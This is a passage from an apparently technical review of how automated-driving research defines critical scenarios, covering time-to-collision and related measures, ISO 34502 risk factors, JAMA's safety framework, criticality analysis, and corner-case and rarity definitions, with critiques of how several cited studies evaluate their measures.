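Westhofen and colleagues conclude that engineers have to choose measures to suit the task. TTC works well when one car follows another, but it is much less valid at junctions, where paths often cross but two vehicles are seldom predicted to reach the same point at the same instant. They recommend using several measures together to find critical scenarios in motorway data, and say that suitable limits may differ for human and automated drivers. They define criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the traffic situation continues. Under this definition, each measure estimates some part of that risk, so a short TTC is evidence that an encounter was critical but does not by itself make it critical.

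### Testing the measures against labels

To test a measure of criticality, researchers need to know, independently of that measure, which encounters were critical. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, had to create that information themselves. They took 161,744 frames containing about 5.5 million objects from DeepAccident, a synthetic collection of traffic scenarios that include crashes. They then judged whether each object in each frame was critical, which they defined as the car needing to perceive it to avoid a dangerous situation.

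They say that no standard way to label criticality exists, mainly because criticality has no standardised definition, so they used two methods. The first combines three existing measures and labels an object critical only if it fails the RSS test, has a TTC below 3 seconds and exceeds a limit on the Crash Index Function, which accounts for the severity of a possible collision. The second compares the car's known path with the area that the object could reach. For a pedestrian, who can turn at any moment, this area is roughly a circle whose radius is the pedestrian's speed multiplied by the length of time considered. For a vehicle, it depends on speed and on how sharply the vehicle can steer. This method labels an object critical if it collides with the car or could cross the car's path.

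Gamerdinger and colleagues then scored six existing measures by precision, the share of flagged objects that are labelled critical, and recall, the share of objects labelled critical that the measure flags. F1 combines the two and is low when either is low. For pedestrians, TTC had a recall of 0.03 and a precision of 0.99, so it flagged only about 3 of every 100 critical pedestrians, but nearly all the pedestrians it flagged were critical. Hydén's time to accident flagged nearly everything, which gave it a recall of 0.97 but a precision of 0.09. RSS had the highest F1 for pedestrians, at 0.39. Across all road users, F1 ranged from 0.09 for the Crash Index Function to 0.35 for RSS.

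These poor scores are hard to interpret because Gamerdinger and colleagues never state which of the two labelling methods they used. If they kept the same limits throughout, they can't have used the first method as printed. Its formula requires every critical object to have a TTC below 3 seconds, so TTC would have a recall of 1 instead of 0.03. The formula may contain a mistake, and meeting the limit for one of the three measures may have been enough. But then TTC, RSS and the Crash Index Function would each have a precision of 1, and the Crash Index Function scored 0.14 on pedestrians. The scores are probably based on the second method, or on a mixture that the paper doesn't describe.

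If they used the second method, TTC's low recall is unsurprising. The label counts every pedestrian who could reach the car's path by turning towards it, whereas TTC assumes that pedestrians stay on their current course, and most pedestrians beside a road are walking along it or away from it. The recall of 0.03 therefore mainly reflects the difference between the two definitions, and does not mean that TTC misses 97% of the pedestrians who are about to be hit.

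The same problem affects the methods that did well. Gamerdinger and colleagues propose a new measure for pedestrians, which checks whether the area a pedestrian could reach overlaps the area the car could reach. It had the best F1 for pedestrians, 0.57 (though the precision and recall they report would give 0.61). But the measure is built much like the second labelling method, so the two are likely to agree.

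They also trained statistical models to predict the labels. The best, a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees), had an F1 of 0.94 in their results table and 0.96 in their abstract. Its inputs included each object's type, position, size, direction and relative velocity, and the labelling rules use largely the same quantities. The model can therefore score very well by approximating the rules, even if the rules have little to do with danger. The score is also somewhat inflated because they chose the model's decision threshold to maximise F1 on the test data.

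Collisions would make a better check. DeepAccident contains simulated crashes, so researchers could test which measures signalled danger a second or two before impact, and how often they did so when no crash followed. Neither labelling rule could influence the result, though the test would not settle what counts as a near miss.

### Danger relative to normal traffic

A fixed limit also doesn't account for what is normal on a particular road. Motorway drivers in dense traffic routinely follow one another at gaps that would be unusual on an emptier road. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, address this by defining how extreme a scenario is compared with what normally follows the same traffic history.

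They begin with the last second or so of movement around a car, which they call the history, H. Many futures could follow it. In each one, the smallest PET between the ego vehicle and any of the surrounding vehicles has some value, y. Let F_H(y) be the share of normal futures in which this smallest PET is y or less. A tester who wants a scenario at risk percentile p then needs a PET of

q_H(p) = the smallest y for which F_H(y) is at least 1 − p.

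For p = 0.9, the target is the value that separates the most dangerous tenth of futures from the rest. The PET at this fixed percentile changes from one history to the next.

Each recorded history has only one recorded future, so nobody can observe F_H directly. Liu and colleagues trained a model to estimate it from thousands of short clips from highD, a collection of motorway recordings. In these clips, the smallest PET was one second or less in 32% of futures when the history contained three to five vehicles, and in 61% when it contained nine or more. A one-second PET is therefore at about the 68th risk percentile in sparse traffic but the 39th in dense traffic.

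A second model generates the scenarios by producing future paths for all the vehicles together and, in the last steps, adjusting them to bring the smallest PET closer to the target. Liu and colleagues took 96 histories, requested five percentiles for each and repeated every request three times with different random noise. Of the 1,440 resulting scenarios, 1,422 came within 0.05 of the requested percentile. When they turned off everything that depended on the request, only 16% did. With their reconstruction of an earlier method, which aims for a given level of PET-based risk, 14% did.

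The result shows that they can place a scenario almost exactly where they want on their own scale, but not that the scale is right, because they used the same estimate of F_H to set the target and to judge the outcome. They tested that estimate separately on 11,649 clips. Across all the clips together, its probabilities were off by at most about 0.01 in the dangerous part of the range and by up to 0.08 elsewhere. This is good accuracy, but all the data come from highD, and a city junction would need a new model.

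Liu and colleagues also had a simple rule-based program drive the ego vehicle. The vehicle braked hard in fewer than 5% of scenarios up to the 70th percentile and in 13% at the 90th. At the 90th percentile, another vehicle rear-ended it in 15% of scenarios. The surrounding vehicles followed fixed paths and could not brake, so Liu and colleagues interpret these collisions as a sign of pressure from behind.

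Under this definition, testers must choose the measure. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment for cars following one another, with TTC in place of PET, and met 98.6% of the requests. The method works with either measure, but the two can rank the same futures differently. Percentiles can put the futures in order only after someone has decided what "more dangerous" means.

The method also doesn't specify which percentile makes a scenario critical. Roughly a tenth of the futures of any history lie beyond the 90th percentile, however quiet the road is. If testers adopted that limit, they would find about as many critical futures on an almost empty motorway as among tailgating lorries. And if everyone on a road follows too closely, doing so is no longer unusual there, although the drivers have no more time to stop. As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues propose adding a physical limit,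 such as a PET below one second, and choosing histories in which the requested percentile reaches it. This brings back the fixed limit, with the percentile as an additional filter.

### Adding perceived risk

Other researchers add people's sense of danger to the physical measures. *Perceived Time To Collision as Public Space Users' Discomfort Metric* (2024) tests experimentally whether the TTC that pedestrians perceive can indicate how uncomfortable they feel near e-scooters. An operator of automated cars has reason to care about discomfort as well as danger, because a car that passes people safely at half a metre may still frighten them.

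Naturalistic driving researchers have also returned to human judgement, fifty years after Hayward proposed a number to make the detection of near misses objective. McClafferty and Walker (2024) note in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* that near-crashes are hard to define and their severity is hard to rate, because there is no impact to measure. In their method, observers rate severity on four levels, balancing the vehicles' movements, the likely outcome and perceived risk.

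*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines perceived and physical risk in a formula for searching large sets of recordings. The first part, the "driver risk field", represents where a driver would sense danger. It is strongest just ahead of the car, fades with distance and reaches further at higher speeds. The second part represents the physical severity of a collision, which grows with the other road user's speed and the difference in speed between that road user and the car. The formula multiplies the two parts to get the risk at each moment.

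They made the change partly because more than half of the scenarios in their data had no TTC risk at all, while a few extreme values pulled up the average. Their combined score gives most encounters some risk, so software can rank them. They trained a neural network to predict this score from a short stretch of traffic, then tested it on FLUID, a set of recordings from busy urban junctions that comes with its own risk labels. The network reached an AUC of 0.79, which means it would score a randomly chosen hazardous scenario higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 79% of the time.

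Because FLUID's labels come with the recordings, this test is less circular than scoring a model against the rule used to train it. But Xiong and colleagues calculate the perceived part of the formula from distance, speed and steering angle, not from drivers' ratings, so the test doesn't show that this part matches what drivers perceive. A driver dazzled by low sun might feel no alarm until the pedestrian was directly in front of the car, but the formula would give the same risk with or without the glare.

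## The view that a critical scenario contains something that raises risk

A definition based on outcomes can overlook the low sun in the pedestrian example. Under ISO 34502, engineers instead look for conditions such as glare, and a scenario that contains one is critical whatever the outcome. They can therefore call a scenario critical before any car has driven through it.

### The definitions in ISO 34502

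ISO defines three terms that fit together:

- A risk factor is a condition of a scenario that makes harm more likely, more severe, or both.
- A critical scenario includes one or more risk factors.
- A hazardous scenario is one in which harm occurs "unless prevented by an entity other than the ADS".

In the pedestrian example, the low sun is a risk factor because it may hide her from the camera, and her step into the road is another. These factors make the scenario critical however the car responds. Whether it is also hazardous depends on how a particular ADS handles it. It is hazardous if the car hits her or if she saves herself by jumping back, but not if the car stops in time. Engineers test critical scenarios largely to find out which are hazardous for their system.

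A scenario can apparently be hazardous without being critical. If a computer fault steers a car off a straight, dry and empty road, harm occurs even though nothing in the surroundings made it more likely. ISO leaves such faults to other standards.

The main attraction of this view is that engineers can identify danger from its causes, without waiting for crashes or near misses. If they know that low sun can blind a camera, they can test for it in advance. Knowing the cause also helps them find a remedy. A short time-to-collision shows that an encounter was close, but engineers who know that low sun was the cause also know what to change in the simulator, and can consider adding a second kind of sensor or keeping the car off the road at that hour.

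*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) compares this with driving lessons. Learners hear that they should slow down on a wet road because it offers less grip. Because they understand the reason, they can cope with wet roads they have never seen.

The definition also doesn't depend on one system's record, so engineers can compare old and new versions of the software on the same critical scenarios.

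### Starting from the road or from the system

ISO describes two ways to look for scenarios that might be hazardous. Engineers can start from the scenario space, the range of situations relevant to where the ADS will drive, and look for risk factors in it. Or they can start from the system and ask how its weaknesses could lead to harm.

ISO compares this pairing to two established methods in safety engineering. Fault tree analysis works back from an unwanted event to its possible causes, while failure modes and effects analysis works forward from the possible failure of a part to its consequences. Each method can reveal dangers that the other misses. ISO says that findings from the system can inform the analysis of scenarios and can themselves become test scenarios.

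ISO 34502 concentrates on the scenario space. To keep the analysis independent of any one product, engineers consider only general physical limits, such as every sensor's limited field of view. They exclude random hardware faults and cases where a machine-learning model detects an object but misclassifies it. So a strange object in clear view, which Li and colleagues count as natural distribution shift, would mostly belong in the system-based analysis.

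Adversarial attacks also fall between the scenario-based and system-based analyses. ISO gives the example of stickers that cause a sensor to misread a traffic sign. Engineers use a separate cybersecurity standard to decide which attacks are relevant, then return to both analyses to check whether the ADS can withstand them.

The independence is only partial. ISO accepts that the exact values that make a risk factor most dangerous depend on details such as the number and position of the sensors. Low sun straight ahead is a serious problem for a car that relies on a forward camera, but a much smaller one for a car that also has radar and lidar. The definition of a risk factor requires harm to become more likely, but doesn't specify for which car.

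### Traffic, perception and vehicle control

ISO 34502 has annexes on traffic-related, perception-related and vehicle-control-related critical scenarios. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) uses the same three groups in its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), because it divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and a different kind of disturbance can upset each. The table compares the three groups with the division into static and dynamic cases.

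| JAMA's disturbance | What it upsets | Examples | Li and colleagues' division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detecting the surroundings | Glare, a dirty sensor, a blocked view | Static for glare, no obvious branch for a blocked view |
| Traffic | Choosing a path and speed | A cut-in, a car merging from a side road | Dynamic |
| Vehicle dynamics | Carrying out the chosen movement | A slippery road, a gust of wind, a badly distributed load | No branch |

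JAMA argues that traffic and natural conditions can combine in endless ways, but sensors, road users and tyres obey a limited number of physical principles. Engineers can therefore work through the principles one by one. Cameras depend on visible light, radar on radio waves and lidar on infrared light, and anything that blocks, weakens or scatters these can disturb perception. Because "rain" is too vague for this purpose, JAMA asks engineers to place it in two separate groups, as a loss of sensor signal and as a loss of grip.

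For traffic, JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022) combines the shape of the road, the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and the position and movement of another vehicle. This gives 58 combinations, or 24 on motorways. JAMA checks them for gaps against crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan. The 2026 version added pedestrians.

The static and dynamic split leaves out vehicle dynamics. This group covers cases in which the ADS detects everything and makes a sensible decision, but the car doesn't move as intended. In 2022 JAMA proposed testing low grip, side wind and a bend together. On a Japanese motorway, the car would have to stay in its lane at 100 km/h with a friction coefficient (the grip between tyre and road) of 0.3, a side wind of up to 10 m/s and a bend with a radius of 460 metres. The bend alone requires a sideways acceleration of 1.7 m/s². If the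 road is not banked, that uses more than half of the available grip, even without wind.

JAMA also combines the groups, so the car has to avoid collisions in the traffic scenarios even during a perception or vehicle disturbance. The later library by Li's group combines dangers in a similar way, but JAMA's combinations can also include a loss of grip.

The perception group covers another case missing from Li and colleagues' list, the broken-down lorry just beyond the crest of a hill. This case fits JAMA's definition of an obstructed-view scenario, in which other vehicles, roadside structures or the shape of the road hide something.

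JAMA describes the resulting set of scenarios as finite and systematically comprehensive. That is plausible for physical causes, but a neural network can misclassify an odd-looking vehicle in good light, with a clean lens and no obstruction, and optics can't predict that mistake. The crash data are also a better check on the traffic scenarios than on the other two groups because, as JAMA notes, public driving data often don't record why a sensor failed or a car lost stability.

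### Criticality analysis

German researchers have developed another way to find risk factors, called criticality analysis, in publicly funded projects on automated vehicle safety. ISO 34502 has an annex on this method too. *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, by Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, describes the aim as reducing endlessly varied traffic to a finite, manageable set of findings that explain how critical situations arise.

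The basic unit of the analysis is a criticality phenomenon, which is a factor or combination of factors associated with increased criticality. Criticality again means the combined risk to everyone involved. Examples include a pedestrian hidden behind parked cars, heavy rain, and a cyclist illegally riding over a pedestrian crossing. "Associated" is weaker than ISO's wording, which requires a risk factor to increase the probability or severity of harm. The purpose of the analysis is to find a cause behind the association.

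Koopmann and colleagues use a slippery road as an example. The analyst first defines the phenomenon in a way that can be detected in data, in this case as a friction coefficient of 0.4 or less. The analyst then checks whether it is associated with higher measured criticality and whether an already known phenomenon explains it. If it is new, the analyst draws a graph of suspected causes and effects. Rain and freezing temperatures might lead to ice, ice to low friction, and low friction to a car that can't brake or steer as the situation demands. The analyst then estimates how strongly low friction itself affects criticality and drops the phenomenon if the effect is too small.

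For measured criticality, they use the higher of two ratios, the brake threat number and the steer threat number. The brake threat number is the braking a situation requires divided by the braking the car can achieve, so the car cannot stop in time if the ratio is above 1. In the pedestrian example, the car needs to brake at 3.2 m/s² if it responds at once. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, it can brake at about 7.8 m/s², and the ratio is 0.41. With a coefficient of 0.4, it can brake at only 3.9 m/s², and the ratio doubles to 0.82. If the ADS also takes half a second to respond, the car needs to brake at 4.2 m/s², and the ratio reaches 1.07.

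Recordings alone may give a misleading estimate of such an effect. Snow, for instance, makes roads slippery but also keeps many people at home. Slippery roads may then look safer than they are, because there are fewer cars to hit. Koopmann and colleagues use the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate these influences. With C for measured criticality and μ for friction, one simple way to write the effect is

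effect = E[C | do(μ = 0.4)] − E[C | do(μ = 0.8)].

E stands for the average. The term "do" means that the analyst sets the friction to a value and leaves the rest of the model, including the amount of traffic, unchanged. The calculation depends on an accurate graph, so an analyst who forgets that snow reduces traffic will get the wrong answer.

If the effect is large, the analyst looks for a rule that reduces it. In their example, the ADS does not drive when the temperature is 0 °C or lower and at least 10 mm of rain or snow falls per hour. They prefer this to a general rule such as always keeping 5 metres from other road users. That rule would lower average criticality, but a car that follows it can still skid on an empty icy road.

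This method makes the risk-factor view depend partly on the outcome-based view, because the analyst uses a criticality measure to decide which factors matter. The choice of measure can therefore change the list of factors. An analyst who used only required deceleration, which does not depend on the road surface, could find that ice has no effect in the pedestrian example and remove it from the list.

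As *Criticality Analysis* (Neurohr, 2021) acknowledges, the claim that the list will eventually be complete assumes that the number of phenomena is limited and that the relevant ones will appear as the data grow. Analysts would then know they were nearly finished when few traffic conflicts remained unexplained. The researchers justify these assumptions by comparison with human driving skills. That comparison is reasonable for hidden pedestrians and icy roads, which endanger any driver, but less convincing for dangers specific to machines. For example, recordings of people driving do not show which reflections cause lidar errors.

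### Finding risk factors in recordings

Software needs a precise definition of each phenomenon to find it in recordings. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) built an ontology for this purpose in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*. An ontology is a formal description of the things in a domain and the relations between them. Once it defines "pedestrian" and "hidden", for example, software can infer that a recording contains a hidden pedestrian.

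They started from a catalogue of roughly 300 phenomena described in ordinary language and formalised 16 of them. Some were easy to state exactly, but others, such as misconduct, were so broad that the researchers covered only certain forms, including driving at night without lights. Many needed a numerical limit. Rain counted as heavy at 10 mm an hour, and a pedestrian or cyclist counted as having access to the road if they were within 4 metres of it.

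They then applied the software to inD, a set of drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four junctions in Aachen. They selected 16 scenarios totalling three minutes and examined one scene per second. In 183 scenes with 361 different road users, the software found 114,922 instances of the phenomena, an average of 628 per scene.

Westhofen and colleagues convert this to 1.74 instances per road user per scene, but they appear to have divided by all 361 road users, who were spread over 16 scenarios. Dividing by the roughly 23 road users in each scenario gives about 28, which fits their breakdown by junction. In that breakdown, hidden lane markings and other hidden road infrastructure account for 76% to 95% of the instances. Strong braking was very rare at one junction and absent from the other three.

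In one example from the same recordings, the software worked largely as intended. A car approached a junction where parked vehicles hid a pedestrian, and the driver had to brake hard when the pedestrian appeared. The software detected that the driver and pedestrian couldn't see each other, that the car was passing parked vehicles at a high relative speed and, later, that the car and pedestrian were close together. But it didn't report strong braking, because the car's deceleration was just below the threshold of 4.61 m/s². The researchers acknowledge that this weakness is inherent in yes-or-no definitions.

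The study is good evidence that software can find these phenomena in recordings, but weak evidence that they indicate danger. Among 1,386 pairings of a car and a pedestrian, the two had intersecting paths in 7 of the 853 with an occlusion and in 1 of the 533 without. The correlation between occlusion and intersecting paths was only 0.04 and rests on eight cases. Both are phenomena, and neither is a measure of criticality. The study compared the phenomena with such measures in only one scenario, in which an occlusion preceded a time-to-collision of 0.6 seconds. According to the study itself, a safety case would need this comparison across representative sets of scenarios.

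### How much risk is enough?

If three minutes of ordinary traffic contain over 100,000 instances of possible risk factors, almost every real drive contains at least one. Under ISO's wording, any increase in the probability or severity of harm is enough to make a scenario critical. Speed makes a collision more severe, so on a literal reading a car that drives at 50 km/h instead of 30 is in a critical scenario. The definition needs a degree or a threshold to separate critical scenarios from ordinary ones, but it doesn't include one.

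Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, illustrates the problem with a parked truck that hides a cyclist. It immediately calls the scene safety-critical, then asks at what point the situation becomes dangerous.

Defenders of the definition can reply that it is meant to start an analysis, not to label recordings. In ISO's process, engineers identify reasonably foreseeable risk factors, organise them into critical scenarios and collect these in a catalogue. They then choose concrete tests, run them and evaluate the results. A broad definition makes sense at the beginning because a trivial scenario only takes some time later, whereas engineers may never test a serious one they leave out.

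This view works well for people who design tests. It is less helpful when a developer reports that an ADS passed 10,000 critical scenarios, because light drizzle could be the only risk factor in all of them. Li and colleagues' list has the same problem. Engineers also need to set priorities, even at the start of an analysis. A catalogue of 300 phenomena has 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible sets of three. Some of these combinations can't occur, but nobody could examine all the rest in equal depth.

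JAMA's scale divides driving into four conditions. In a normal condition, there is no risk. In a pre-critical condition, contributing factors exist but do not immediately lead to danger, such as a load that looks likely to fall from the vehicle in front. The condition becomes critical when a collision or other hazard is imminent and the car has to act at once, and unavoidable when the car can no longer prevent the accident.

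JAMA excludes pre-critical conditions from its common tests because it regards anticipation as an area where manufacturers compete. In 2022 it also warned that a car that brakes for every potential danger may create new dangers for surrounding traffic. But a pre-critical condition such as an insecure load makes harm more likely, so it is a risk factor, and a scenario that contains it is critical in ISO's sense. JAMA's critical condition is much closer to the near-miss view, even though its framework also derives critical scenarios from risk factors.

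The table applies both sets of terms to five versions of the pedestrian example, although ISO wrote its framework for motorways. The entries are interpretations of the terms' general wording. The last version assumes that the pedestrian stops in the car's path and the car cannot swerve. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car needs about 33 metres to stop but has only 30.

| What happens in the low sun | Critical (ISO) | Hazardous (ISO) | JAMA's condition |
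|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian waits at the kerb | Yes | No | Pre-critical |
| She steps out and the car stops in time | Yes | No | Critical |
| The car fails to brake and she jumps back | Yes | Yes | At least critical |
| The car never detects her, and she walks clear without noticing it | Yes | Probably not | Critical |
| The car brakes at once on a slippery road and hits her | Yes | Yes | Unavoidable |

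All five versions are critical in ISO's sense, so an engineer cannot use the term to decide which to examine first. The fourth is the most awkward because ISO's terms, read literally, put it in the same class as the version in which the ADS detected the pedestrian and stopped the car. In the fourth, the ADS failed to detect her when she was half a second from its path, and she escaped harm by luck, without anyone having to prevent it.

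## The view that a critical scenario is a rare or unfamiliar one

A perception model can misclassify an odd-looking vehicle even when there is no near miss or known risk factor. Researchers who worry about such failures look for scenarios that are rare or unlike anything in the ADS's training data.

Researchers use several terms for rare or unfamiliar scenarios. A corner case is, loosely, an unusual situation that a system may handle badly, and many authors use "edge case" to mean the same thing. Long-tail events are the many kinds of event that each happen rarely. An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from a model's training data. The first three terms usually describe traffic, whereas the last describes an input relative to one model's training data.

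### Unfamiliarity as a warning

The best argument for this view is that neural networks learn from examples, so a network trained on a million cars and three bears will probably be much worse at recognising bears. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, call the long tail of rare events the "core obstacle" to large-scale deployment, because training data contain so few of them. If they are right, engineers who know what is in the training data can predict where an ADS is weak before it has had a crash or a near miss. The engineers also don't need to know why a scene would cause trouble, as they would if they were looking for risk factors.

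Software can give this warning automatically. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that learn from ordinary recordings to predict the next frame of a video. The software compares each prediction with the frame the camera records, and a large difference suggests that something unusual has happened. Other networks compress an image and rebuild it, which they tend to do less accurately when the content is unfamiliar. Engineers can train both kinds without examples of corner cases. They can use the result as an alarm in a moving car, or in the laboratory to pick out recordings worth adding to the training or test data.

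The approach also suits hazards that are hard to assess with the usual criticality measures. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E* that time-to-collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, which has no fixed shape.

### Levels and layers of corner cases

Breitenstein and colleagues sort corner cases into five levels, roughly in order of how hard they should be to detect. In a pixel-level case, part or all of the image has values outside the expected range. A domain-level case is a large, steady change in how the world looks, such as after a move to a different country. Object-level cases are things the system has not seen before. Scene-level cases are familiar things in unusual places or numbers. Scenario-level cases are unusual patterns of events, so the software needs a sequence of images to detect them.

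Heidecker and colleagues extended this scheme from cameras to lidar and radar in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021). They grouped the levels into a sensor layer, a content layer and a temporal layer. The table shows how the two schemes correspond, with examples from Breitenstein and colleagues. The last column is an interpretation of how each example would be classified under the static and dynamic division.

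| Level | Layer | Example | Li and colleagues' division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor | The setting sun blinds the camera | Static: sensor noise |
| Domain | Content | A car from continental Europe arrives in Britain, where everyone drives on the left | No obvious branch, though snow would be static |
| Object | Content | A bear stands in a residential street | Static: object noise |
| Scene | Content | A storm has blown a tree onto the road | No obvious branch |
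| Scenario | Temporal | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer | Dynamic |

Heidecker and colleagues replaced the pixel level of the sensor layer with a hardware level, for faults in the sensor, and a physical level, for problems with the signal that reaches it. In the version of their table that Bogdoll and colleagues reproduce, the hardware example for a camera is a dead pixel and the physical example is dirt on the lens. For lidar, the examples are a broken mirror and black cars that disappear from the readings. For radar, they are low voltage and interference. Heidecker and colleagues also added a layer for software errors, such as a failure to detect an object.

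Li and colleagues cite both schemes as classifications of natural distribution shift, which they count as static. This fits the pixel and object levels and most of the domain level, but the scenario level consists largely of what they call dynamic cases. The schemes divide corner cases by whether software could find them in one image or would need several, which is close to how Ding and colleagues use "static" and "dynamic". *Space, Time, and Interaction*, by Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, proposes a separate classification of corner cases for recordings that contain only the paths of road users.

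None of the 28 situations that Breitenstein and colleagues describe involves a deliberate attack, such as tampering with a sign, an object or an image. But their scheme could include the broken-down lorry just beyond the crest of a hill, because the lorry is a familiar object in an unusual place, at least once the camera can see it.

### Rare compared with what?

Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an unusual scene because it contains familiar objects in an unusual quantity. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to treating traffic jams as anomalies because the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. An empty motorway would be more unusual for these systems than a jam.

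Schmidt and colleagues therefore define a corner case by reference to the training data. Let D be the data that a perception model learned from. A new sensor reading x, with correct label y, is a corner case if and only if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0,

which means that this combination of reading and label has a probability close to zero in the training data. They distinguish two kinds. In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks familiar but contains an object that the training data lack. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image has changed:

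P_D(x) ≈ 0 and P_D(y) > 0.

Their example is a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with no bad weather and no aeroplanes. For this model, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case, and a foggy street would be a covariate one. If engineers add foggy images to the training data, fog stops being a corner case for the retrained model, although the fog itself has not changed.

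This removes the contradiction over traffic jams and gives developers the obvious remedy of collecting the missing data. But the formula is hard to apply directly, because two photographs of a street are practically never identical, so almost every new image has a probability of zero in a finite set of old ones. ISO has the same difficulty with the frequency of a concrete scenario. In practice, Schmidt and colleagues use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then estimate how far these numbers are from those of the training images. Someone then has to choose the distance at which an image counts as a corner case.

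An ADS may also fail in conditions that its training data covers. If a developer trains an ADS on thousands of images with low sun, glare becomes familiar and is no longer a corner case under this definition, but it may still hide a pedestrian who steps into the road.

Other papers judge rarity by different comparisons. Heidecker (2022), in *Detecting Corner Case in the Context of Highly Automated Driving*, counts scenarios that appear very rarely or not at all in a recorded dataset. Xu, Lin and colleagues refer to how often an event occurs in daily driving. The same scenario can be rare by one comparison and common by another. A school bus stopped with its lights flashing may be a daily sight on a particular American street but scarce in recordings that a company made mostly at night or in the summer holidays. Driving on the left is unfamiliar to a system trained in France but normal in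 Britain. If a paper calls a scenario "rare" without naming the comparison, readers can't tell whether the events are rare or the recordings are incomplete.

### How two datasets select their cases

CODA is a collection of images for testing whether object detectors recognise unusual things on the road. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, include an object only if it meets two conditions:

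- Risk: it blocks, or is about to block, a path that the car could take.
- Novelty: it belongs to none of the common classes in driving datasets, or it is an unusual example of a common class.

They took 1,500 images from three existing datasets and labelled 5,937 objects in 34 classes. About two-thirds of the images came from ONCE, whose million scenes were too many for people to search unaided. Software first grouped the lidar points into objects and removed background objects, such as trees and buildings. It then removed whatever an existing detector recognised as a common object. People checked the remaining scenes, about a tenth of the total, and kept 1,057, or roughly 0.1% of the million.

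Most of the corner cases in CODA are traffic cones, barriers and similar objects, which are common on real roads. CODA counts them as novel because it takes its list of common classes from another dataset, SODA10M, which has no class for them. Its measure of unfamiliarity therefore depends largely on which classes SODA10M leaves out. CODA also provides little evidence about domain-level cases, since 75% of its images show clear weather.

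The rule also affects how to read the results. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets scored at most 12.8% on CODA's main measure, an average of the share of objects found. But more than 90% of the objects belong to novel classes, and Li, Chen and colleagues note that a detector with a fixed set of classes cannot detect objects outside it. The low score is good evidence that such detectors are a poor basis for deciding whether the road is clear, but much weaker evidence about how often an ADS would hit something, since a car may also have lidar that detects an obstacle without classifying it.

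Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving covers events as well as objects. It contains 4,021 segments of driving, recorded with eight cameras. Xu, Lin and colleagues report a total of about 12 hours, but they also say that each segment lasts 20 seconds, which would make about 22 hours. They sorted recordings into 11 categories, including roadworks, cyclists, cut-ins, debris and special vehicles. Software then searched each category using written criteria and automatic labels for objects, maps and predicted movements. The criteria include a cyclist losing control nearby, a pedestrian crossing in poor visibility and an emergency vehicle that requires the car to pull over.

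In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the software selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that selection, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Xu, Lin and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that the events are rare in daily driving.

However, none of the published criteria sets a limit on how often an event may occur. They cover fairly routine driving, such as merging on a motorway or meeting a group of cyclists, as well as dangers, such as debris that could damage the car or vehicles that come too close. The 0.03% is the share of driving that passed both rounds of selection, so it depends on how strict the software and the reviewers were. It doesn't measure how often any particular kind of event occurs.

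Xu, Lin and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score test scenes from their Waymo dataset and from other datasets for rarity, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Waymo scenes scored highest. But the prompt described levels of rarity in terms of "complexity, risk, and long-tail factors", so a dangerous but common encounter could earn a high score. The comparison suggests that Waymo's scenes are more demanding than the others, but it cannot separate rare scenes from risky ones.

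### Rarity and danger

Many authors treat rare scenarios and dangerous ones as the same thing. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states that edge cases are difficult to capture because safety-critical events are underrepresented in recordings. It also describes a method that rewards software for creating danger, measured by time-to-collision and similar quantities, and reports that this produces more "corner cases" than random sampling. In that passage, "corner case" means something close to a near miss. *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (2023) equates rare and critical events in the phrase "critical driving events, the corner cases".

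*HERMES* (2026), which presents a driving system built on models that process both images and text, describes Waymo's dataset as emphasising "rare and safety-critical long-tail scenarios". Its examples include vulnerable road users, a category that covers all pedestrians and cyclists. These road users are not rare in cities, though they are at greater risk in a collision than people in cars.

Even the same researcher may use different definitions. Heidecker co-wrote *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021), which describes corner cases as "unexpected and possibly dangerous situations". His own 2022 paper mentions only their rarity in the data.

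Rarity and danger can occur separately, as these examples show:

| | Dangerous | Harmless in itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | A left turn across oncoming traffic | Following a car at a steady distance on a dry road |
| **Rare** | A driver going the wrong way on a motorway | A person in a dinosaur costume on the pavement |

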